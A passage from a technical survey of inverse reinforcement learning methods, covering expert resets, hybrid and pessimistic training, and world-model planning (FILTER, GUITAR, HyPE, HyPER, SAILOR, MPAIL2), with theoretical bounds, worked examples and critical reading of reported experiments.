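1. A Q-network learns to match the diffusion policy's score, with an extra term that pushes the Q-value of each expert action above those of slightly altered actions. A value network then learns $V$ by minimizing the average of $e^{Q-V}-(Q-V)-1$ over actions from the reference policy. The minimum lies where $e^{Q-V}$ averages 1, which makes $V$ the log of the average of $e^Q$.
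2. The gradient leaves a constant open in each state. An offset network chooses these constants so that the implied rewards $Q-\gamma V(s')$ have small squares, and so that Q-values are zero in absorbing states. The value network then trains again to fit the new Q-values.
3. A reward network learns to predict $Q-\gamma V(s')$ by regression.

The second stage serves as the anchor, but its rule is a convention, like IQ-Learn's squared penalty, which returned a wrong reward for the robot. The second stage also squares estimates based on a single next state without GLADIUS's correction, so it is biased when transitions are random. The extra term in the first stage is poorly suited to a noisy expert. If the expert happens to steer at angle 1 in the bell-curve example, this term favours 1 over nearby angles, including better ones closer to zero.

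The tests covered three simulated mazes, a kitchen in which a robot arm performs four subtasks, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The eight baselines were IQ-Learn, ML-IRL and its offline version, AIRL, ValueDICE, the offline method CLARE, and two adversarial methods that use diffusion models, DRAIL and DIFO. The table gives times in hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy. The correlations compare learned and true rewards on the same state-action pairs.

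| Task | Fastest baseline | IQ-Learn | Loop-Free IRL | Speed-up over fastest baseline | Correlation, Loop-Free IRL | Correlation, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 (AIRL) | 6.88 | 0.43 | 3.2 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 10.10 | 1.07 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 10.88 | 1.80 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 13.72 | 1.87 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
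| Push-T | 1.57 (AIRL) | 8.55 | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pen | 3.79 (CLARE) | 14.88 | 1.71 | 2.2 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

These figures roughly support the claimed speed-up of two to three times. All of them come from the method's developers, who have published their code. The times measure how long each method takes to process the same number of steps, not to reach a given quality. Loop-Free IRL also needs a second dataset, recorded with the reference policy. It used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze but only 19 for the kitchen.

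With the default settings, policies trained on the learned reward reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the small maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. In the small maze, halving or doubling the margin by which expert actions must score higher than nearby actions cut the success rate to 57% or 61%. The evidence that the method works reliably on new tasks is therefore weaker than the evidence that it speeds up training, which is fairly good.

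### Errors from rare actions and rare states

All of these methods build the reward from an estimated policy, so errors in the policy carry over to the reward. Logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. If an action has probability 50% and the estimate is half a percentage point too low, its log-probability is off by 0.01. If the true probability is 1%, the same error changes the log-probability by 0.69. The error bound for GenPQR contains the factor $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the smallest action probability, so the problem is worst for an expert who almost never takes a bad action. Replacing every estimate below 1% with 1% avoids extreme values, but it overstates the Q-value of an action with a true probability of 0.01% by $\ln100\approx4.6$.

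Errors in rarely visited states can spread to other states through $V$. Suppose the analyst knows the reward for staying put in each of the robot's two states and uses these rewards as the anchor. The robot stays in the dock 71% of the time, but the estimate is 64%, a typical error with about 40 recorded visits. The term $-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ is then too high by 0.105. Staying leads back to the dock, so the error repeats at every step, and $V$ for the dock is too high by $0.105/(1-0.9)=1.05$. As a result, the inferred reward is 0.95 too low for moving from the corridor to the dock and 1.27 too high for leaving the dock. For comparison, the largest true reward is 1.

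This reward reproduces the estimated policy exactly, so a good fit doesn't rule out the mistake. A good fit also doesn't confirm that the expert plans as the model assumes, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability is optimal for some reward. Rust's algorithm and the constrained formulation usually limit the reward to a few parameters. This makes the estimate less sensitive to any one state, but biases it if the true reward lies outside the chosen family.

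## Starting the learner from the expert's states

Methods that fit a Q-function or a policy to the demonstrations avoid the forward problem, but they are least reliable in states that the demonstrations rarely cover. A learner with a simulator can keep the forward problem and make it much easier by using the demonstrations to choose which states to explore from. It does this with expert resets, which start training episodes from states that the expert visited instead of the usual starting state.

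In the tree with 2 actions and 20 steps, a learner that starts at the root needs about 10.5 million interactions on average to find the one leaf with a reward. If the reward is at the expert's leaf, the learner can instead start just before the expert's last step, try both actions, and keep the one that earns the reward. It then starts one step earlier and tries both actions there, following each with the action it has already chosen for the last step. With two trials per step, working back to the root takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 interactions. A tree with 40 steps takes only 1,640. If the reward is at any other leaf, every policy is expert-competitive.

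### Earlier algorithms for a known reward

Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning in *Policy search by dynamic programming* (2003). The algorithm starts from a baseline distribution for each step, a guess at how often a good policy visits each state at that step. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it picks the policy that earns the most reward on average from states drawn from the baseline distribution, given the policies already picked for later steps. With two actions, picking each policy is a classification problem in which each state's label is the better action and its weight is how much better that action is.

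If every choice comes within $e$ of the best available total reward, the learned policy is at most $Te$ worse than any policy in the class whose distribution of state visits matches the baseline. A mismatch adds at most $T^2$ times the average difference between the two distributions, so a poor baseline can make the guarantee useless. Finding the best memoryless policy for a partially observed problem is NP-hard, and the algorithm doesn't contradict this because its guarantee depends on a baseline that someone has to supply. In one test, Bagnell and colleagues took the baseline from a simpler controller for a two-legged walking robot, and the new policy's penalty per step was 31% lower than that controller's.

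Storing a separate policy for each step is awkward when episodes are long. No-regret policy iteration, from Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014), trains a single policy. It tries actions in states from the baseline, then follows the current policy to estimate each action's value. It updates the policy with a no-regret learner that uses the data from every round so far.

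Both algorithms need a reward and a good set of starting states. In IRL, the demonstrations supply the states, but the reward is unknown.

### MMDP and NRMM

Swamy and colleagues adapted both algorithms to an unknown reward in their 2023 paper. The first adaptation, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), works backwards through the episode:

1. Put the learner in states that the expert visited at step $t$, beginning with the last step.
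2. Have it take a random action in each of them, then follow the policies already trained for later steps until the episode ends.
3. Compare the total reward that follows the expert's action with the total that follows a candidate policy's action. Choose the policy for step $t$ that makes this gap smallest under the worst candidate reward.
4. Move to step $t-1$ and repeat.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, MMDP reaches an error of at most $\epsilon$ at one step after a number of interactions of order

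$$\log\!\Big(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. Doubling the horizon multiplies the main factor by 8 for each step and by 16 for the whole run. This is polynomial, unlike the lower bound for ordinary IRL, but it is very loose. Suppose we want to guarantee at least half the reward on the tree, and we set the bound's unstated constants to 1. The bound then drops below the number of interactions needed to try every leaf only at a horizon of about 50, even though the backward search needs just 420 interactions at a horizon of 20.

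The second adaptation, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), trains one policy for all steps. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a random step, put the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step, and have it take a random action.
2. Let it follow its current policy to the end of the episode, and record what happens. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose the reward under which the expert's complete trajectories outscore the learner's by the most.
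4. Score each recorded random action by the total reward that came after it, and add these scores to those from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy to choose high-scoring actions across the whole collection, with an entropy bonus.

One round of NRMM has the same interaction bound as one step of MMDP. The number of rounds needed depends on how fast the average regret falls. It typically falls as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds.

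In step 3, NRMM compares complete trajectories because the partial ones that follow a reset give a noisier comparison. If the rewards at different steps are independent and equally variable, the variance of the comparison at a horizon of 100 is about 50 times lower with complete trajectories.

Both algorithms have dual versions, which fix a reward in the outer loop and then search for a policy by starting the learner from the expert's states. Swamy and colleagues proved that these versions work, because the policy only has to compete with the expert. In an early draft, they had concluded that the dual versions would fail, because the best policy for a candidate reward may visit states far from the expert's, where expert resets don't help.

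### The price of expert resets

The guarantee for both algorithms has the form

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\bar\epsilon\,T^2,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average training error. This is the same quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell found for behavioural cloning. Expert resets spread the training episodes over the expert's whole path, but after training every episode begins at the start.

Suppose the horizon is 100 and one wrong action at the first step sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses the reward for the rest of the episode. If the learner makes this mistake 10% of the time and no others, it loses about 10 units of reward per episode. But only one training episode in 100 starts at the first step, so the average error during training is 0.001. The bound gives $0.001\times100^2=10$, which matches the loss. With ordinary starts, every training episode would include the first step,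 so the measured error would be 0.1 and the loss would be at most 0.1 times the horizon.

### Why resets can still beat cloning

MMDP and NRMM share cloning's worst case, but they can do better in problems where the learner can compensate for its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three rows. At each step, the learner can move up, move down or stay. The expert always stays in the middle row, and the goal is to avoid the bottom row.

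Suppose MMDP has already trained the policies for every step after the first. They all go straight, except that the policy for the second step moves down 10% of the time. Cloning picks "straight" for the first step because the expert does. With a horizon of 100, the learner then has a 10% chance of spending 99 steps in the bottom row, an average loss of 9.9. A learner that tries each first action and then follows its own later policies finds that it should move up, because if it moves down at the second step, it lands in the middle row and loses nothing.

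This result depends on how the learner judges the outcomes. Swamy and colleagues generally assume that the class of rewards contains the negative of every reward in it. Step 3 of MMDP would then choose "straight" after all, because copying the expert's action leaves no gap under any reward, while moving up leaves one under the negative of the true reward. NRMM and the dual version of MMDP don't have this problem, because they fix one reward before improving the policy.

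### Mixing expert resets with ordinary starts

FILTER, also from the 2023 paper, uses an expert reset with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise starts the learner in the usual way. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives NRMM, and $\alpha=0$ gives essentially ordinary IRL. Lowering $\alpha$ during training lets the learner first find a reasonable policy near the expert's path and then correct the mistakes it makes on its own.

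The best policy that FILTER finds satisfies

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\min\big(\bar\epsilon\,T^2,\ \bar\epsilon_{RL}\,T\big),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the error on the expert's states and $\bar\epsilon_{RL}$ is the error from ordinary starts. At a horizon of 1,000, the first term is smaller only if $\bar\epsilon$ is less than a thousandth of $\bar\epsilon_{RL}$. The formula simply takes the better of two existing bounds and gives no guidance on choosing $\alpha$. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove more, because a low error on a mixture of states doesn't easily translate into a useful bound for either part.

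The experiments tested FILTER on three simulated robots from the PyBullet suite (a walker, a hopper and a half-cheetah) and on two large mazes that a four-legged "ant" has to cross. Each method received 25 demonstrations on the PyBullet tasks. Cloning matches the expert under those conditions, so the experiments made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. Neither the demonstrations nor the maze tasks included these random actions. The main comparison was with an improved version of GAIL that differed from FILTER only in its starting states.

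Over ten seeds, FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions on four of the five tasks. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked better than 1 for the PyBullet robots, while 1 worked best in the mazes. This is probably because a walking robot must learn to accelerate from rest before it can match the expert's gait, whereas the main difficulty in a maze is finding the way. Swamy and colleagues recommend a higher $\alpha$ for tasks that are harder to explore. Gradually lowering $\alpha$ didn't work better than keeping it at 0.5.

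These results are good evidence that expert resets speed up learning in a simulator, but they don't test the theorems directly. The program trained on every state after a reset instead of only the first, which could weaken the bounds by a factor of $T$. The researchers didn't run MMDP, since episodes of up to 1,000 steps would have required 1,000 policies. The plots also include only the interactions used to improve the policy. For every 5,000 of these, both FILTER and the baseline also used four complete trajectories, or up to 4,000 interactions, to update the reward.

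### When the learner can't copy the expert

The 2023 analysis assumes that the learner could adopt the expert's policy. This assumption fails for a robot with weaker legs than the demonstrator, or a car that can't read a traffic officer's hand signals. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which expert resets can then mislead the learner. The learner may practise from states it can't reach by itself, such as the middle of a backflip. It may also reach a state but be unable to continue as the expert did, as when a gripper without a sense of touch brings a peg to a hole but fails to insert it.

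No algorithm can handle every such case efficiently. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound under which the number of queries can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner can ask for the expert's Q-values or query a generative model. They therefore introduce a condition on the policies available to the learner. The advantage $A^\pi_r(s,a)$ is the extra total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with following policy $\pi$ there. The completeness error is

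$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a A^\pi_r(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi_r(s,a)\big]\Big\},$$

with $s$ drawn from the expert's states. The first term is the improvement from choosing the best action freely in each state, and the second is the largest improvement that an available policy can make.

Suppose the traffic officer waves cars left and right equally often. Obeying is worth 2, disobeying is worth 0, and the current policy turns at random, for an average of 1. A driver who sees the signal can gain 1 in each case. A car that can't see it has to act the same way in both cases and gains nothing, so the difference for this policy and reward is 1. If the officer always waved cars left, the difference would be zero, even though the car still couldn't see the signal. The condition therefore requires only that the learner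 find improvements as good as the expert's, not that it match the expert's abilities.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between a no-regret reward update and the backward search of Bagnell and colleagues, with any choice of reset states. With resets to the expert's states and unlimited expert data, its guarantee is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\le T\epsilon_\Pi+T^2\epsilon+T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{n}},$$

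where $\epsilon$ is the error of each policy choice and $n$ is the number of rounds. More interactions reduce the second term and more rounds reduce the third, but nothing reduces the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues stress that the first term grows only linearly with the horizon when $\epsilon_\Pi$ is constant. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, however, so no policy can fall more than $T$ short of the expert. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is well below 1. That is a strict requirement, because the definition takes the worst case over all available policies and all candidate rewards. The authors also acknowledge that the condition doesn't measure whether a learner can recover from its mistakes.

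### Choosing better reset states

If the expert's states can mislead the learner, it should practise in the states that the best policy available to it would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but other recordings, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot of the same build, may cover those states. GUITAR mixes such data into the resets while still using only the expert's data to choose the reward, as Swamy and colleagues had already suggested.

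How useful the extra data are depends on a coverage coefficient $C_B$, the largest ratio between how often the best available policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the extra data. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a corridor and 2% of the extra data come from there, $C_B$ is at least 5. If none of the data come from the corridor, $C_B$ is infinite.

With $N$ expert samples and $M$ extra ones, the finite-sample bound favours using the extra data when

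$$C_B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{N+M}}\Big)<1+\sqrt{\tfrac CN},$$

where $C$ grows with the logarithm of the number of policies and rewards. For $C=25$, $N=100$ and $M=10{,}000$, $C_B$ has to be below 1.43. As $N$ grows, the limit approaches 1, which only perfect coverage can meet. The bound therefore supports extra data mainly when demonstrations are scarce. It doesn't capture the more intuitive benefit of practising in states that the learner can actually reach.

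The main experiments test that benefit, with about 100,000 samples from the expert and another 100,000 from a policy that the learner could follow.

| Task | What the learner can't copy | Source of GUITAR's reset states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze with a blocked corridor | The expert's route | A policy trained in the blocked maze | The only interactive method to solve the maze |
| Ant maze with a limit of 50 steps | The second half of the route | The part of the expert's route within the limit | Faster learning than FILTER |
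| Ant and humanoid with altered bodies | The expert's exact movements | A policy trained on the altered body | Faster learning than ordinary IRL |

FILTER can't run in the last test because putting the learner in the expert's states would require deforming the learner's body. The altered humanoid, for instance, had different joint limits and a 50% larger thigh.

The results show that the choice of reset states matters, but GUITAR had unusually good data in these tests. In the blocked maze, its reset states came from a policy that ordinary reinforcement learning had already trained to solve that maze. Anyone with such a policy could copy it directly. The cloning baselines used the expert's data, alone or mixed with that policy's data, so the tests don't show whether GUITAR beats cloning that policy alone.

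The success of resets depends on more than good coverage. In the large ant mazes, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the expert's data into trajectories shorter than 500 steps and longer ones. Resets to the short trajectories alone worked as well as resets to the full dataset, while resets to the long ones failed. The states in the short trajectories were closer to the goals, but no theory yet predicts which subsets will work.

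### Can the learner be reset at all?

The main objection to these methods, which Swamy and colleagues acknowledge, is that few real systems can be reset to the expert's states. If a robot drops a cup halfway through pouring, no command can put the arm, the cup and the liquid back where they were in the expert's demonstration. Some simulators can only restart from fixed starting states, and a demonstration recorded by a camera may not include the joint speeds that a simulator needs to recreate the expert's state. Resets are easier in text generation, because a program can restore any partial text exactly.

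One reply is that a robot can train in a simulator and use only the finished policy in the real world. This is reasonable when the simulator is accurate and its state can be set freely. But if the simulator's dynamics are wrong, the learner practises solutions that may fail on the real robot.

The learner can also approach the expert's states without a reset. It first trains a cloned policy on the demonstrations. In each training episode, the cloned policy acts for a random number of steps, and then the learner takes over. This "roll-in" needs only the ordinary start states, but it uses extra interactions, and the clone's errors compound. If the clone has a 5% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step and never returns, it is still on the path 36% of the time after 20 steps, but only 0.6% after 100.

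Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested roll-ins on three simulated robots with less than one full episode of expert data: 50 state-action pairs for the ant, 100 for the humanoid and 600 for the hopper. GUITAR's cloned policy also trained on data from the expert with some random actions mixed in. Roll-ins helped more when the cloned policy performed better, and on the humanoid, where it performed poorly, they brought no visible benefit. Roll-ins are therefore a weak substitute for resets on tasks that are hard to clone, which are often the tasks where the learner most needs help exploring.

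## Hybrid training, pessimism and local search without resets

A robot that can't be reset to the expert's states can still train on recordings of them. Like expert resets, the methods that do this rely on the fact that the inner loop doesn't have to find the best policy for each candidate reward.

### What the inner solver has to achieve

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this fact into a general result that covers any policy solver. Suppose the game runs for $N$ rounds, with reward $f_i$ and policy $\pi_i$ in round $i$. The solver only has to satisfy

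$$\sum_{i=1}^N\big[J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big]\le\mathrm{Reg}_\pi.$$

They call this quantity expert-relative regret. The expert replaces the best response in the dual form and the best fixed policy in the primal form.

The reward player still uses a no-regret algorithm. Write $\mathrm{Reg}_f$ for its total regret when payoffs are divided by the horizon $T$, and $\bar\pi$ for the random mixture of the policies. For the true reward $r$,

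$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\le\max_f\frac1N\sum_i\big[J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi_i,f)\big]\le\frac1N\sum_i\big[J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big]+\frac{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_f}{N}\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi+T\,\mathrm{Reg}_f}{N}.$$

The first inequality holds because the true reward belongs to the class, and the other two are the regret guarantees of the reward player and the solver. The argument doesn't involve the best policy for $f_i$, so there is no need to find it.

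In the tree with 2 actions and 20 steps, suppose each candidate reward assigns 1 to the expert's leaf and 2 to some other leaf, which changes from round to round. A solver that computes a best response has to find the leaf with reward 2, which takes about half a million episodes on average, and its policy jumps to a different part of the tree in the next round. An expert-competitive solver can follow the demonstrated path and collect 1 every time. No reward can then distinguish the learner from the expert, and the game ends.

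The 2023 proof by Swamy and colleagues required the policy to compete with the expert in every round. Ren and colleagues require this only on average, which is all that some model-based solvers guarantee.

The weaker requirement is a drawback for anyone who wants to recover the reward. In the tree example, the last candidate reward function still assigns twice as much reward to a leaf the expert never visits, so a better planner trained on it would leave the expert's path.

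### Mixing the expert's data with the learner's

Hybrid reinforcement learning trains on the learner's own experience together with a fixed dataset that covers a good policy. In IRL, the demonstrations can serve as that dataset. Ren and colleagues' model-free algorithm, HyPE, repeats three steps:

1. Change the reward slightly to favour the expert over the current policy.
2. Run the policy in the environment and combine the new transitions with transitions from the demonstrations.
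3. Fit the Q-function to the mixture, using the current reward, and improve the policy. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times before changing the reward again.

The program recomputes the reward of each stored transition whenever it uses that transition, because a reward saved in an earlier round would be out of date. Ren and colleagues found that this improved performance.

For the theory, they assume that the inner loop runs HyQ, a hybrid form of Q-learning published by Song and colleagues in 2022. After $M$ inner iterations per round, the bound is

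$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\le O\!\left(\frac{T^2}{\sqrt M}\right)+\frac{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_f}{N}.$$

The number of inner iterations must therefore grow as $T^2$ to keep the first term linear in the horizon. If the horizon is 100 and the unstated constant is 1, 10,000 iterations give a first term of 100, half the largest possible gap when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Reducing the term to 1 takes 100 million iterations.

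The bound also assumes that the expert's policy is available to the learner and that the data cover the states and actions this policy visits. The class of Q-functions must satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that one Bellman update of any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. The environment must have a low bilinear rank, a measure of how many independent kinds of prediction error the learner may have to discover. For an unstructured table, this rank can be as large as the number of states, so the bound doesn't imply a fast solution to the million-leaf tree, where resets give a stronger guarantee.

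Ren and colleagues tested HyPE on four MuJoCo robots with 64 demonstrations and a limit of one million interactions. As in the FILTER experiments, random actions sometimes replaced the learner's own. HyPE approached the expert's performance with fewer interactions than ordinary moment matching, FILTER and IQ-Learn, and its advantage was larger on the harder robots. Ren and colleagues suggest that HyPE did better than FILTER because it uses the expert's actions as well as states.

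### Expert actions in the critic's targets

Wu and Choudhury measured the effect of a similar change on the maximum entropy IRL algorithm whose interaction counts appeared earlier. Their first modification, expert replay bootstrapping, fills half of each training batch with expert transitions, so the learner sees high-reward states without finding them itself. Mixed batches worked better than batches with only expert data or only learner data, but expert shares of 25%, 50% and 75% had no consistent ranking. The learner's data is needed because training on expert data alone doesn't lower the Q-values of bad actions.

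The second modification, expert Q bootstrapping, raises the low targets that Soft Actor-Critic produces when its policy lags behind. On demonstrated transitions, the data also contain the expert's next action $a'_E$. The algorithm combines it with the policy's own choice $\tilde a'$ to estimate the value of the next state $s'$:

$$V(s')=\alpha\log\Big(e^{Q(s',a'_E)/\alpha}+e^{Q(s',\tilde a')/\alpha}\Big),$$

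where $\alpha$ is the temperature. This is the soft value of choosing between the two actions. If the expert's action has a Q-value of 5, the policy's has 3 and $\alpha=1$, the result is 5.13. The policy's action still contributes because the Q-function may be wrong about the expert's, and because trying high-valued actions exposes errors in the Q-function.

The following table gives the number of iterations, of 15,000 interactions each, needed to reach 70% of the expert's return.

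| Robot | Standard algorithm | Expert data in replay | Expert data in replay and targets | Total speed-up | Interactions with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times | 0.1 million |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.1 times | 1.7 million |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.4 times | 1.3 million |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times | 1.4 million |

Training on HalfCheetah took 180 iterations instead of 331 to reach 90% of the expert's return. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new targets, and replay alone saved less than 5%. The 18-fold speed-up on Hopper is an outlier, and the other three robots still needed more than a million interactions.

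On a small tree, Wu and Choudhury varied how quickly the policy adapted to the Q-function. The new targets helped most when the policy adapted slowly and made little difference when it adapted quickly, which supports their explanation. The modifications also helped in most tests with f-IRL. In one variant on Walker2d, however, the new targets reduced the divergence that the algorithm was minimizing without improving the true return.

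### Pessimism about untried actions

Expert data in the replay buffer show the learner a good path, but not that the other paths are bad. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a standard solver may therefore still try every branch of the tree. They replace that solver with offline reinforcement learning, which was designed to learn from a fixed dataset. Offline methods give low values to actions outside the data because they collect no new experience that could correct an overestimate.

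One way to define this pessimism is as a game over the data $\mathcal D$. The policy maximizes its advantage over the recorded actions, $\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)]$. The Q-function minimizes the same quantity plus a penalty for inconsistency with the data:

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-(\mathcal B^\pi Q)(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

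Here $\mathcal B^\pi Q$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under $\pi$. In the tree, the demonstrations never include a right turn, so the penalty doesn't constrain the Q-value of turning right. With rewards of at least −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that value can be as low as −100. The recorded left turns lead to a reward, so the policy turns left without exploring the other million leaves.

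The algorithm starts with the expert's transitions in its buffer. In each round it runs an offline solver, updates the reward, runs the new policy in the environment and adds the results to the buffer. The learner therefore trains on its own mistakes, unlike in fully offline imitation.

Wu and colleagues tried four offline solvers: conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL), AWAC and LB-SAC. AWAC weights recorded actions by their advantage, and LB-SAC uses an ensemble of Q-functions. Each run used about 64 demonstrations. The table gives the number of iterations before the learner stayed at 90% of the expert's return for five iterations in a row, with the same solver's number in ordinary offline reinforcement learning in brackets.

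| Inner solver | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic with expert replay | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 (54) | 48 (110) | 107 (14) | 52 (16) |
| IQL | 78 (65) | 180 (128) | 6 (18) | 16 (8) |
| AWAC | 141 (104) | 12 (24) | 22 (44) | 16 (8) |
| LB-SAC | 25 (23) | 150 (28) | 34 (34) | 26 (15) |

Pessimism was faster in 14 of the 16 cases, the exceptions being IQL and LB-SAC on HalfCheetah. AWAC's advantage on Hopper is well within the error bars. The choice of solver also matters, since IQL was the fastest on Walker2d and the slowest on HalfCheetah.

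Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between the two sets of iteration counts and conclude that better offline solvers should lead to better IRL. This evidence is suggestive at best. Part of the correlation arises because some robots are harder for every solver. Comparing solvers only on the same robot reduces the correlation to about 0.41, and on Walker2d it is negative. The offline runs also used different data, about half of which came from a much weaker policy.

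The clearest evidence for pessimism comes from a small ant maze, where the learner with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for Soft Actor-Critic with expert replay.

### Resets inside a learned model

A learner can also use the mixed data to fit a model of the transition rule, then start from any state inside the model. HyPER, the model-based algorithm of Ren and colleagues, fits its model to expert and learner transitions in each round, then improves the policy in the model, starting from the expert's states. It needs real interactions only to see how the current policy behaves and to collect data, since the trial and error takes place in the model.

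The model has to be accurate in two places. If it is wrong along the expert's path, the learner misjudges what copying the expert would earn. If it is wrong where the learner goes, the learner may rely on rewards that exist only in the model. Training on both datasets addresses both errors and gives the bound

$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\le\big(\bar\epsilon_\pi+2\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_M}\big)T^2+\frac{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_f}{N},$$

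where $\bar\epsilon_\pi$ is the average policy error and $\bar\epsilon_M$ the average model error, measured as relative entropy. The square root makes this demanding. At a horizon of 100, a model error of one in a million still contributes 20 to the bound.

In practice, HyPER needed far fewer interactions than the bound implies. Ren and colleagues stopped its MuJoCo runs after 150,000 interactions and gave the model-free methods a million. HyPER still matched or beat the baselines. In two large ant mazes, moment matching, FILTER and IQ-Learn all earned no reward. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning unless it also used expert resets. HyPER did not need real resets to beat cloning, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets required. However, HyPER's model had already trained on 80,000 recorded transitions from the maze, which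 gave it a head start.

FILTER had solved such mazes in the 2023 experiments. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's strongest maze results also used hybrid training, which the original paper didn't mention explicitly. So some of the success that seemed to come from resets may have come from the expert's actions in the training data.

### Searching for a correction before each action

HyPER uses its model during training and then acts from a finished policy. SAILOR, the method in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, keeps planning while the robot acts. It starts with a diffusion policy cloned from the demonstrations, which proposes the next eight actions. A planner then looks for a correction $\Delta$ to this plan that maximizes

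$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h R(z_{t+h})+\gamma^k V(z_{t+k})\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the world model's compressed description of the state, $R$ is a learned reward for resembling the expert, $V$ estimates the reward beyond the plan's $k$ steps, and the expectation is over the model's predictions. The planner samples 256 corrections, scores each one in the model, and samples again near the best. After six rounds, the robot takes one action and plans again from its new observation.

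The cloned policy runs for about 20% of the interaction budget, so that the world model, reward and value function can train on its typical mistakes. The full system then collects the remaining data. The reward changes once for every 100 updates of the world model and value function, which helps the value function adjust to each new reward. At intervals, the cloned policy also trains on the planner's corrected actions, so later searches start from a better plan.

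The researchers tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks with camera images. They used three dataset sizes per task and allowed 100,000 to 500,000 interactions. SAILOR outperformed a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations in every comparison. On three tasks, they gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations, five to ten times as many as SAILOR had, but its success rate levelled off below SAILOR's. A model-free IRL method that trained the diffusion policy directly didn't match SAILOR even with five times as many interactions.

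A stronger search could also find plans that exploit errors in the learned reward. Raising the number of samples from 256 to 2,048 didn't reduce the success rate, so this was not a problem at that scale. But 500,000 interactions amount to at least 2,500 attempts at a task with a 200-step limit, and training took 36 hours on one GPU.

### Local search on real robots

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) brought this kind of search to physical robot arms. Its method, MPAIL2, starts without a cloned policy or any pretraining and uses demonstrations that contain no actions. It learns a world model, reward, value function and policy together while the robot practises. Some of the planner's candidate plans come from the policy, and the planner samples the rest itself.

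The table compares success rates after training runs of under an hour. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the best saved version and the second for the last one. The cloning baseline is a diffusion policy that also received the expert's actions.

| Task | Cloning | World model without a planner | MPAIL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 94% | 64% / 34% | 100% / 62% |
| Pick up and place an object | 12% | 16% / 16% | 82% / 68% |
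| Put a mug on a plate | 34% | 4% / 2% | 55% / 35% |
| Push a block, one external camera | 26% | 29% / 26% | 63% / 59% |

An IRL baseline with neither a planner nor a world model never succeeded. Neither did a reinforcement learning method that received rewards and the expert's actions, though Han and colleagues didn't train it to convergence. The pick-and-place result, reached in under 40 minutes, is strong evidence that IRL with a world model can work on a real robot. The figures for the best versions are biased upward because the researchers chose those versions after testing them for success. By the last version, MPAIL2 had fallen below cloning on the first task and was level with it on the mug task.

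The same caution applies to transfer. When the robot had to place the object in the opposite direction, starting from the earlier task's networks raised the best success rate from 53% to 94%, but the last versions succeeded 43% of the time without transfer and 47% with it.

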